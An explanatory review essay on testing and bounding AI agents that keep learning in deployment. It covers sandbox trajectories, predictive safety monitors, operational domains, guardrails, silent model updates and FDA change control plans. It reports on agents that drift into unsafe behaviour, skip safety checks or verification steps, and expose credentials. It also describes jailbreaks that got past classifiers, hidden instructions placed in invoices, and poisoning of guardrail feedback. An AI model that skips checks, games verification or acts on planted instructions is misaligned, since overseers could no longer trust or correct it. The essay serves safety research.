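Testing after every ten projects may miss the start of some changes. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that long coding sessions can make models depart from their usual assistant manner, and that this change can be present at the earliest point measured. It would therefore be worth testing after the first project as well. A single intervention restored the usual manner in nearly all the cases measured.

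The 20 copies give 12,000 answers to the risky requests but only 20 independent histories. If none of the copies became unsafe, the 95% upper bound on the share of such histories that lead to unsafe behavior would still be 14%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 copies and 15,000 simulated projects. Even then, the bound would apply only to histories like the simulated ones.

### Forecasting from the runs

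Pacchiardi and colleagues would use the sandbox results to train a predictive monitor, which forecasts a system's later profile from its current state and one or more upcoming interactions. In the example, one training case would be a copy's memory after 20 projects, its next ten projects, and its measured behavior after 30. Twenty copies with five such stretches each give 100 cases. The monitor can learn from these without anyone understanding how the agent works internally.

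Longer forecasts are harder because the agent's actions affect what it encounters next. The monitor should therefore give accurate probabilities and signal when a trajectory is becoming less predictable. A monitor given only past test scores might extrapolate copy B's steady rise, but it would miss copy C's jump and would probably need to read the notes to predict it.

Existing monitors do more limited jobs. Lin, Qian and colleagues built a dataset of 10,000 conversations, half of them harmful, to train and test a monitor in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026). The monitor predicted 88.3% of safety failures, on average 2.4 turns in advance, with a false alarm rate of 12.3%. At these rates, if one conversation in 1,000 were heading for harm, more than 99% of alarms would be false. That might be acceptable if an alarm led to a closer automatic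 check, but not if it ended the conversation.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that reads a request and the memories retrieved for it, then predicts whether they will cause a violation. It caught 97% of violations in a simulated medical office and 98% in a simulated university registrar's office, but its scores imply that roughly half of its alarms were false. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes experiments that neutralize one memory at a time to find which one causes a harmful action. Doing this for every memory during use would be too slow, so the results are used to train a faster monitor.

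These monitors warn of a coming failure or identify a risky memory, but none of them forecasts how an agent's general behavior will change over its next ten projects.

### When small differences grow

A monitor trained in a sandbox relies on similar histories leading to similar behavior, but in a chaotic system, a tiny initial difference grows exponentially. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare this with weather forecasting, where meteorologists understand the equations well but can't measure today's weather precisely enough to make detailed long-range forecasts.

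The Lyapunov exponent, Λ, measures how fast such differences grow. If it is positive, a difference of size δ reaches size one after about

ln(1/δ)/Λ

steps. With Λ = 0.5 per session, a difference of 0.001 takes about 14 sessions. Measuring the initial state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only another 14. Randomness in a system's outputs doesn't remove the problem, since random systems can have positive exponents too.

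There is some evidence of such sensitivity in the text models write. In *Chaos in reason* (2026), researchers slightly disturbed a reasoning model's internal state. The disturbed and undisturbed runs produced identical tokens at first, but once one token differed, the texts quickly diverged. The researchers could not estimate a reliable overall exponent because text changes in whole tokens. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists measuring the exponent for text generation as an open problem.

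Two copies of a coding agent may write the same function differently and both still ask before deleting files, so different wording does not necessarily mean different safety behavior. For a safety forecast, it matters most whether their profiles diverge.

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often web-browsing agents succeeded, running each experiment three times under identical conditions. Giving the agents a memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On 180 tasks involving the software site GitLab, the gap in success rate between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 to 7.8 percentage points with one type of memory.

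The order of tasks also mattered. In the usual order, which starts with easier tasks, this memory raised the success rate by 1.5 points, a gain that could be due to chance. In shuffled orders, it lowered the rate by 4.5 points. Some of the agents' notes were plausible but useless, such as advice to use an API in an environment that allowed only browsing. Giving the agents better information when they wrote their notes recovered 31% of the loss.

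These results show sensitivity, but they don't establish the exponential growth that chaos would require. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of variation. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' safety tests, violations still tended to rise after the earlier interactions were shuffled, although one memory system's violation rate dropped substantially.

Sensitivity is also less of a problem for mapping than for forecasting. People in London can predict that next January will be colder than next July, even though they can't predict the weather on a particular day. Evaluators might similarly learn how often copies go wrong without knowing which ones will.

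### More than one place to end up

The other obstacle that Pacchiardi and colleagues describe, which mainly affects mapping, is that a system may have several attractors. An attractor is a region of behavior that a system tends to move toward and then stay in, and its basin is the set of starting points that lead there. If every sandbox run starts in the same basin, evaluators will never see the other attractors.

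A coding agent might, for example, develop a habit of asking before risky actions and recording each user's limits. Another copy of the same agent might skip a check, see nothing go wrong, and save a note that checks are unnecessary. That copy would then skip more checks and save more such notes.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) found a related pattern in debates between AI models. When two copies of the same model debated for 20 turns, their responses moved toward a region characteristic of that model across 20 topics. Selected debates ended in similar regions when repeated with different random seeds. When a model debated a different one, its responses often moved toward its partner's region, though some models moved much more than others.

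Ko and Geiping's result suggests that the choice of simulated user matters. If the same model plays every user in a sandbox, the runs may show only where the agent settles with that model. Ko and Geiping mostly measured the content and style of the text, so their result doesn't show that models settle into unsafe behavior.

Two runs that start almost identically and diverge exponentially can show that a system is chaotic, and a single run that settles in a new region can reveal another attractor. But no finite set of runs can rule out chaos or further attractors, because the system might behave differently from an untested starting point. Two copies of a language model can also diverge because of random sampling, so researchers need to control the randomness or repeat the runs many times before concluding that the model is chaotic.

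Pacchiardi and colleagues say it is an empirical question how common and severe these obstacles are in real systems. An evaluator has to rule them out to support a claim about every history, but not to support an assurance about average behavior, because a rare bad attractor barely changes the average. However, an attacker could deliberately look for that attractor.

### Objections to the proposal

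Perhaps no general-purpose system that keeps learning can avoid both obstacles. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say that only experiments like those they propose can settle the question. That is a good reason to begin the experiments, though it doesn't show that they will succeed.

Another objection is that developers already can't test every agent before release, because users build new kinds of agents around existing models. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that evaluators need better ways to handle this, and they regard trajectory testing as part of the solution because such agents also adapt.

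Output filters remain useful for clearly harmful text, but they could miss new capabilities and propensities or detect them too late. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' monitor is a middle option. It checks retrieved memories, which can catch many problems before the agent replies, without forecasting the agent's long-term behavior.

Developers could also object that they already map possible behavior by red-teaming and by testing versions with extra training. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that the aim is similar, but argue that current practice ignores information about how a particular deployment will develop. Finally, researchers on traditional online learning already test systems after each learning step, which works for a few well-defined tasks. But a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user has too many tasks and copies to test this way.

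### When safety measures no longer come last

Safety measures currently have the advantage of coming last, because a model's weights don't change between its final tests and the next version. If a system keeps learning in use, deployment becomes another stage of training, but nobody has chosen the training material with safety in mind. For instance, a sales agent might learn that exaggeration closes deals.

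Continued adaptation could weaken several safety measures. Tests done before release would cover an earlier version of the system. Removing dangerous material from the training data would help less, because the system could learn the same material later, perhaps in pieces too small for a filter to detect. Monitoring the system with a second model would also be harder. If the monitor shared the system's memory, the system could influence the monitor through what it stored there. Without that memory, the monitor would have less information than the system.

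How serious this is depends on where the changes are stored and how large they can get. A developer can still filter or delete an agent's notes, and can test weight updates before they reach users, as Cursor does with Composer. Safety measures lose their advantage when changes take effect without such checks.

### What can evaluators do now?

Evaluators can already run sandbox tests on products with memory and frozen weights. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) report more than 400 runs of 50–200 sessions each, using ten memory systems and six models. In the main experiments, they tested each agent at ten points, and the tests did not change its memory. They measured whether agents still gave correct answers, so a safety evaluation would need to add tests of refusals, honesty and caution. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) provides sequences of tasks for any combination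 of model and learning method, but it measures performance rather than safety.

Zhu and colleagues' 50-session histories contain about 122,000 tokens each, so 300 of them would contain about 37 million. Coding projects would use more tokens, because an agent may read many files and run many commands. A developer can easily fill a memory with synthetic notes, but it's much harder to create a realistic history, with months of events in which each decision leads to the next.

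Evaluators also have to test whole products. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' experiments, agents running GPT-5.4 exposed credentials in at most 10% of tests on OpenClaw but in up to 30% on a similar platform, SecLaw. Updating the model doesn't necessarily reset the product. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that maintained an agent's memory, some systems that repeatedly rewrote their memories lost facts they had kept, while most systems that stored separate records were almost unaffected.

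Weight updates would make evaluation even harder. Evaluators would have to save versions of the weights as well as the notes, and clearing a database would no longer reset the system. A developer can test each update before release if all users share one model, but if each user's copy has its own weights, there are as many trajectories to evaluate as there are users. The Oxford Martin essay suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update. This could be faster than repeating every behavioral test, but no mature method for it exists.

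Researchers have begun to test weight updates in narrower systems. *ContinualDrive* (2026) compares a self-driving planner with its original version after a series of updates, and repeats the training with different random seeds to separate the effect of the updates' order from chance. For robots and similar agents, *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) argues that evaluators should also count the useful updates that a safety check blocks. A check that rejects every update would block all the harmful ones but also prevent the system from learning.

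## Can deployments be kept within what was tested?

Since developers can't test every context, they can try to limit the contexts in which a product is used. Makers of self-driving cars do this with an "operational design domain", which states the conditions under which engineers have assessed a system and its owner may run it. A car might be approved for highways in clear weather but not for city streets or snow.

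In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed operating domains for AI in general, including models with many possible uses. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess such a model's risks for every use at once, so developers should assess each intended use separately. Aviation authorities already work this way. They certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle.

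For a language model, the operating domain has to describe the text it receives as well as its users and tools. The company behind the tutoring app might set these limits:

| Condition | Limit | Means of enforcing it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | School chemistry | System prompt and classifiers |
| Users | Pupils at enrolled schools | Accounts |
| Tools | A calculator | Software permissions |
| Context length | 30 exchanges per session | A counter |
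| Documents | Course material that staff have approved | A list of approved files |
| Memory | None | No store to write to |

Ordinary software can enforce every limit here except the first. Whether a question belongs to school chemistry depends on its meaning, so the company needs a language model or a classifier to decide, and either can be wrong.

The company also has to plan for what happens outside the domain. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), leaving the domain cancels all guarantees that depend on it, even if the system could physically do the task. The system then restricts its plan, hands control to a person, or moves to a safe state prepared in advance, much as some aircraft designs switch to a simple backup. A chatbot can decline to answer, but stopping may not be the safest option for an agent that has already moved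 half of someone's files.

### Telling a model to stay on topic

The easiest restriction to apply is a fixed system prompt. For *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, such as one for personnel questions, listing what each should and shouldn't do. They then asked the assistants exam questions on unrelated subjects. They also had another model rewrite each question to look like part of the assistant's job.

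| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But Lei and colleagues found another way to rewrite questions that got leading models to answer a coding question outside their role, so a high score on this test is weak evidence of how a model will respond to determined users.

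Reminders can help models refuse disguised questions, but they can also make models refuse legitimate ones. When the researchers followed each message with an instruction to focus on the system prompt, Llama-3.3 refused 85.4% of the disguised questions and still accepted nearly all legitimate ones. The same instruction reduced the share of legitimate questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted from 96.7% to 56.6%.

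Safety instructions have a similar drawback. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added one sentence to the system prompts of three Qwen3 models, telling them not to answer questions that violate regulations. Average safety scores rose by 12–15 percentage points, but refusals of harmless questions on sensitive subjects also rose, from 5–6% to 13–14%.

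### Limiting tools and steps

Taking away a tool is more reliable than telling a model not to use it. When an agent needs its tools, a developer can instead fix the order in which it uses them.

*One Step at a Time* (2026) shows why this might be necessary. On a benchmark modeled on banks' identity checks, an agent reached 31–49% of its correct answers without running any of the prescribed verification tools. An evaluator who looked only at the answers would have counted all of these as successes.

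If software gives the agent one step at a time, the agent can't skip ahead, but it also can't compare a step with later ones or use the full procedure to correct its mistakes. The more capable models lost a little accuracy under this restriction. The loss was clearer in branching procedures, where the right choice depends on what comes later.

### Classifiers that read the conversation

A classifier can block a harmful request or response even if the main model would have allowed it. Anthropic's first such system used separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, and attackers found ways past both. Some split a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings", so the answer looked harmless on its own.

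*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that reads each response together with the conversation that led to it. A first check uses very little compute because it reuses activations that the main model has already computed. This check can raise many false alarms because suspicious exchanges go to a second check, which uses more compute, instead of being refused immediately. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the first system.

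Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system. None found a technique that got it to answer all eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Experts did find such techniques against an earlier two-stage version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

That is strong evidence for one narrow area, where an answer is dangerous in almost any setting. It is weaker evidence about a classifier that has to decide whether a question is about school chemistry.

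Classifiers are also sensitive to context. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models as guardrails, filters that judge whether a request or response is safe. Adding harmless Wikipedia passages to harmful requests changed 10.9% of the judgments on average, and 72% of these changes were from right to wrong. When the guardrails judged responses, 8.4% of judgments changed. A single passage caused most of the effect, so limiting the number of documents would not solve the problem. Hiding the documents from the guardrail would avoid the problem, but the guardrail would then miss any harmful instructions in them.

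A statistical guarantee for a guardrail has the same limits as one for the main model. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) offers a guarantee based on a finite sample, but notes that a change in the users, the mix of attacks or the judging model can invalidate it. The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the guardrail.

### Shorter sessions and readable notes

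Lei and colleagues let a personnel assistant answer one disguised off-topic question and then asked it more off-topic questions. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% for plain questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% for disguised ones. These results suggest that resets could help, because a fresh session would remove the earlier failure from the context.

It is less clear how long a session can safely run. In *SEQUOR* (2026), models followed instructions less reliably as conversations went on, with declines of up to 12% over 50 turns in the simpler settings. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found no gradual decline over hundreds of turns, but its test mostly required models to recall stated facts. A developer would do better to set a limit by testing how well the model follows the product's own rules at different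 session lengths than by adopting a general figure. With shorter limits, users also have to re-explain their work more often.

A reset does not delete saved notes. If the notes are ordinary text, reviewers can remove any that are obviously too broad, such as the standing permissions in Liang and colleagues' experiments. But the repair summaries that made Shao and colleagues' agent less likely to refuse harmful requests would have looked like ordinary programming advice. Reviewers therefore also need to test how the agent behaves when it uses its notes.

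### A bound that holds for every prompt

All the evidence so far comes from testing restrictions on samples of prompts. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, prove a limit that holds whatever the prompt contains. Let *F* be a set of forbidden responses, and M(y | x) the probability that the complete system gives exactly the response *y* to the prompt *x*. The system has a domain certificate at level ε if

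M(y | x) ≤ ε for every prompt *x* and every *y* in *F*.

The prompt *x* stands for everything the model reads, so this is a claim about every context.

The method, called VALID, adds a small guide model trained only on text from the allowed domain:

1. The main model writes a complete response *y*, which has probability L(y | x).
2. The guide calculates its own probability for that response, G(y), without seeing the prompt.
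3. If L(y | x)/G(y) is at most 2ᵏᴺ, the system returns the response. Here *N* is the number of tokens in it, and the developer chooses *k*.
4. Otherwise the main model tries again, up to *T* attempts in total, after which the system declines to answer.

The resulting bound is

M(y | x) ≤ T · 2ᵏᴺ · G(y).

The bound holds for a single attempt because the system never returns *y* if the main model's probability of proposing it, L(y | x), is more than 2ᵏᴺ times G(y). Otherwise, the probability is already within the bound. Allowing *T* attempts multiplies it by at most *T*. The right-hand side doesn't include the prompt, so an attacker can't raise the bound by changing the prompt.

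Suppose the guide gives each token of a ten-token off-topic answer a probability of 0.01. With *k* = 2 and one attempt, the bound is (4 × 0.01)¹⁰, or about one in 100 trillion.

Emde and colleagues give the example of a service that handles 10 requests a second, or about 315 million a year. If its operator can tolerate one forbidden response a year, they suggest an ε of about 10⁻⁹.

That calculation covers only a single forbidden response, because ε limits each one separately. A thousand forbidden responses, all exactly at the limit, could together appear in one request in a million, or about 315 times a year. Most would probably be well below the limit, but there are far more than a thousand ways to write an off-topic answer. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the bounds over all of *F* is impractical, so they certify the system against a finite collection of off-topic responses.

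The certificate also lowers accuracy. In a test on medical questions, the unrestricted model scored 73.4%. The score fell to 66.7% with ε at 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰, because the system rejected more correct answers. The example's ε of 10⁻⁹ is close to the stricter of these two settings.

The method's biggest omission is harm within the allowed topic. A medical guide model may assign about the same probability to "double the dose" as to "halve the dose", and Emde and colleagues say that their method probably can't align a model. The guide also doesn't receive the user's question as input. "Once a year" is a sensible answer to a question about tax returns, so a tax assistant might also give it to someone who asks how often to shower. Training the main model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer would help with this problem, but not with harmful answers on the allowed topic.

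### A guardrail that learns from its deployment

A restriction set before release may not suit every customer. For example, one company may let staff share a client's details with colleagues, while another forbids it. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the guardrail adapt while keeping its weights fixed.

In LiSA, a guardrail allows or refuses each request, and users report some of its mistakes. At regular intervals, a stronger model turns these reports into general policies in plain language. One such policy allows even people in confidential jobs to share public information. Where similar cases have different right answers, LiSA adds narrower rules. It uses a general policy only when enough reports support it, about five if none contradict it.

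Kim and colleagues simulated 5–10 days of use on three benchmarks. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed harms and false alarms. It averaged 0.818 without adaptation and 0.962 with it. When a fifth of the reports had the wrong label, LiSA still scored 0.917, compared with 0.854 for a version that used policies without waiting for evidence.

This moves part of the assurance problem to the guardrail. After the first update, each customer's guardrail has its own memory, so tests of the original no longer fully describe it. The wrong labels in the experiments were random, but an attacker could file several matching false reports, and five might be enough to activate a harmful policy. The narrower rules don't have to meet the evidence threshold. Kim and colleagues say their mathematical results support individual parts of the design but do not guarantee the behavior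 of the whole.

But the guardrail should be easier to assure than the agent it protects, because it has only two possible outputs, its memory is readable, and it changes at set times. A developer could run a fixed set of dangerous requests before each update and keep the old memory if the new one lets any through. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a release system that would support this. Each version of a guardrail stays unchanged after release, new versions can run alongside old ones, and operators can return to an earlier version immediately. Rules that no customer should be able to relax could stay in a separate classifier that doesn't learn.

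### Are real deployments narrow enough?

Many commercial deployments already have tight limits. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 16 of 20 case studies used predefined workflows. One agent, for example, always looks up insurance coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. In the accompanying survey, 68% of deployed agents took fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) found that companies put agents into production where they could limit what the agents read and produced.

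However, human review is far from universal. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examined workflows on n8n, a platform for automating office tasks, and found that only 2.78% of them had a person between the model's output and the resulting action.

Even a model with a narrow task can receive a wide range of inputs. A program that pays invoices does one job, but anyone can send it an invoice, and the text may include instructions to change the bank account. The company can't list every invoice in advance, but it can limit the model's actions, and those limits keep working when an invoice is unlike anything in the tests. For example, it can restrict the model to filling in a form, have ordinary software compare the account number with its records, and ask a person to approve any mismatch.

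Keeping deployments within what was tested is least suited to products that people use for a wide range of tasks or inputs. A coding agent is useful largely because it can read unfamiliar code, error messages and web pages. Its developer can limit which files it changes and which servers it contacts, but restricting it to text like that in the tests would make it much less useful. General chatbots are even harder to restrict because they have no single task that determines which inputs to allow.

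### Is it still the system that was tested?

Even a well-chosen operating domain is of limited use if the system changes without notice. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 audit, reviewed the public documentation of seven developers and six companies that host models. None of the 13 gave outsiders enough information to connect a published safety evaluation to the system that users receive.

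In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) reached the same result for nine developers. Seven of them published numerical safety results, so the problem was rarely a lack of testing. A model's name often doesn't identify a fixed version. DeepSeek, for instance, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over 19 months. Anthropic came closest to meeting the standard because it names a fixed version that it evaluated, but outsiders still can't confirm that this version is answering their requests.

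The two audits show that customers mostly have to trust the provider's word that a tested model hasn't been replaced, though neither establishes that a provider secretly swapped in an untested one. This is partly the providers' choice. The hosting company Replicate already identifies each version of a model by a code calculated from its contents, so an evaluator who records the code can later check that the version is identical.

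The surrounding software can matter too. *the name is not the model* compares two routes to a model with the same name. About one refusal in ten on one route, and none on the other, cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was absent from the logged prompt. From outside, nobody could tell whether the model had invented the rule or hidden software had added it.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers that would oblige a provider to act after a change:

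| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in test scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | Responses to a large, fixed set of prompts shift beyond a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, document search, tools or similar parts | Disclose the change within a set time |

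The thresholds would need calibration, and providers might learn to keep results on the fixed tests stable while behavior changed elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving private tests to qualified outsiders. Under a related arrangement with medical regulators, manufacturers agree in advance how they will test later changes.

A company that builds on someone else's model can run its own checks. *RADE* (2026) suggests comparing what two versions of a system do with the same requests:

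D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)],

where gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. If the tutoring company replays 1,000 saved requests after an update and 12 have a different outcome, *D* is about 1.2%, and staff can read those 12. Some of the changes may be improvements. The measure misses cases where both versions answer but only the new one gives dangerous advice, so the company also has to grade the answers themselves.

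*RADE* adds a set of requests that differ from the saved ones to cover new kinds of use. The company could also run new tests when use changes, even if nobody has changed the software. For example, a school's first upload of an unfamiliar type of document or a sudden rise in off-topic questions could trigger them.

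## How do regulators approve medical devices that change after approval?

In the United States, a company needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell most medical devices of moderate or high risk. Medical devices include software that helps diagnose or treat disease. The FDA reviews a particular version of a device and generally requires another submission when the manufacturer needs to change that version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

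*Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) reports that by the end of 2024, manufacturers had filed 53,315 supplements for 1,678 devices that went through the strictest type of review, or about 32 per device. It also notes that approval of some AI devices takes more than a year. A company that wants to retrain its model every few months can't wait that long each time.

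### Locked and adaptive algorithms

The FDA discussed this problem in a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. The paper called an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. Its examples of locked algorithms ranged from simple lookup tables to complex classifiers. An adaptive algorithm changes its behavior through a defined learning process, so the same input may give different outputs before and after an update.

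The AI devices that the FDA had authorized by then were typically locked. The agency wrote that its traditional approach was not designed for software that adapts, and it divided the likely changes into three types:

- better performance with the same kind of input and the same purpose
- new inputs, such as scans from another manufacturer's machine
- a new intended use, such as diagnosing children with software meant for adults

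It proposed that manufacturers describe in their initial application the changes they expect and how they will make and test them. This description became known as a predetermined change control plan.

Predetermined change control plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022. The FDA published final guidance on the plans for AI devices in December 2024 and a new version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. Its priorities for 2026 included final guidance on plans for medical devices in general, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*.

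### What a plan contains

An authorized plan has three parts, which Carvalho and colleagues describe in detail:

| Part | What the manufacturer sets out |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and the reason for it, whether people or software will make it, and whether it will be the same everywhere or differ between sites |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against stated limits, and deliver the update |
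| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect |

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission for each one. A significant change that is not in the plan still needs its own submission.

The guidance also covers changes that software makes automatically, or "continuous learning", in a passage that Clarkston Consulting quotes. So a plan could in principle cover a device that keeps retraining itself in use.

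### An update to a lung-scan device

Fibresolve analyzes chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorized the first version in 2024, along with a plan for changing it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update under that plan. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model, which uses the scan together with the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combines the two models' results. If any of these details is missing, the device uses version 1.

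The manufacturer tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the device flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the device does not flag. Version 2 had to show a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%, and that neither was more than 10 percentage points below version 1's.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
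|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed because both intervals lie well above −10 and both of its scores are clearly above the fixed limits. It classified 228 patients correctly, compared with 222 for version 1. The difference is too small to show that version 2 is better, but the plan required only that it not be much worse.

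The fixed limits would matter more after several updates. If each version only had to come within 10 points of the last, small losses could add up to a large one. Keeping the limits at 30% and 80% for every version prevents this.

Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, but Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that this is not an independent validation. If IMVARIA, the device's manufacturer, kept using these 300 patients, it might gradually select changes that happen to work well on them. IMVARIA is also among the paper's listed affiliations.

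### Does any authorized device learn continuously?

Most AI devices had no plan, but published counts of those that had one are inconsistent. Carvalho and colleagues found 15 among the 1,016 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by the end of 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 among the 168 authorized in 2024 alone.

Uptake does not seem to have changed much since. Of the 27 AI devices authorized in April 2026, 3 had a plan, according to a count by Innolitics, a consultancy that works for device makers (*April 2026*, 2026). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a research letter that calls the low uptake a "missed opportunity" to improve devices.

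A device can have a plan and still not learn while doctors use it. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe Fibresolve as a locked device, and its update replaced one locked version with another after a test. Language model developers follow the same sequence when they freeze, evaluate and release a new model. The law firm Hogan Lovells, writing about a November 2024 meeting, said that the FDA had yet to authorize a generative AI device that continuously learns in the field. The guidance allows for continuous learning, but there is little public evidence of how a plan for it would work in practice.

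### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act also allows for changes determined in advance. According to Carvalho and colleagues, the Act treats medical devices that use AI as high-risk. Providers must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements and repeat this assessment after a "substantial modification".

Changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial, even if the system makes them by continuing to learn after its release. The provider must describe these changes and the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

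Carvalho and colleagues argue that the Act draws no clear line between substantial and other modifications, and gives too little detail on how to write a protocol for changes. Article 96 calls on the European Commission to produce guidelines on substantial modifications.

### Is a language model with fixed weights "locked"?

A language model with fixed weights fits the first part of the FDA's 2019 definition if the whole context counts as "input" and the developer removes the randomness from the outputs. An agent with a year of saved notes would then be in the same category as a lookup table.

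The result is different if the "input" is only the user's latest message. For example, an assistant for people with asthma might keep notes between conversations. In January, a patient asks whether to use an inhaler again, and the assistant tells them to call a doctor if a second dose doesn't help. In February, the patient complains about always being told to call a doctor, and the assistant notes the complaint. In March, the patient asks the same question, and the assistant answers without the warning.

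In the notation used earlier, the message *x* and the weights are the same in January and March, but the rest of the state *z* has changed. The patient sees an adaptive product, while an engineer who counts the notes as input sees a locked model that always handles such notes the same way. The second part of the definition, that a locked algorithm does not change with use, does not settle which view is right, because the memory changes with use even though the model doesn't.

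Randomness can also make the definition of "locked" exclude a system whose behavior is stable. A chatbot with no memory may give two different answers to the same context, so it is not locked in the strict sense, even though the probability of each answer never changes. Meanwhile, a system whose behavior shifts from month to month can count as locked. The definition works better for a scan classifier, which carries nothing over from one patient to the next.

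Change plans have a similar gap. The passage that Clarkston Consulting quotes is about devices that the manufacturer intends to modify, and refers to modifications "to the AI model". The asthma assistant's note changes neither the model nor the manufacturer's software, so it probably wouldn't count as a modification, though adding a memory to a device that had none might.

A regulator could still treat such notes as part of the range of inputs and ask for evidence across that range.

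### What the FDA has said about generative AI

In November 2024, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside advisers, how to handle devices that use generative AI. In the *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), the FDA noted that such devices may have "potentially unbounded outputs". It also expected many of them to be adjusted continuously based on local data, user interactions and changing conditions.

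The committee advised manufacturers to tell the FDA whether their models are locked, what limits they place on inputs and outputs, and how the device is known to fail. It wanted them to measure how repeatable the outputs are and to propose a monitoring plan before release. It also discussed a limited first phase of deployment and considered change control plans a useful framework for monitoring devices across sites.

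In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is not guidance and does not change policy. According to MedTech Dive, the agency acknowledged that a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test. It is therefore considering an approach "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed" (quoted in Axios, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026).

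Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the approach would start with benchmarks of the finished device. Several of the ten proposed areas concern context. Evaluators would check whether the device stays within its permitted tasks during a long conversation, whether hidden instructions can mislead it, and whether it answers consistently when a question is reworded. They would also assess realistic conversations from start to finish, because a chat that begins with general information can drift into directing treatment.

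Manufacturers would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the device on past patients' data or alongside normal care with its outputs hidden from staff. Riskier devices would need stronger evidence. The risk depends on how far the device directs or takes action and on the harm a wrong answer could do. Recommending a cream for poison ivy is low risk, while advising a patient how to adjust insulin is high risk.

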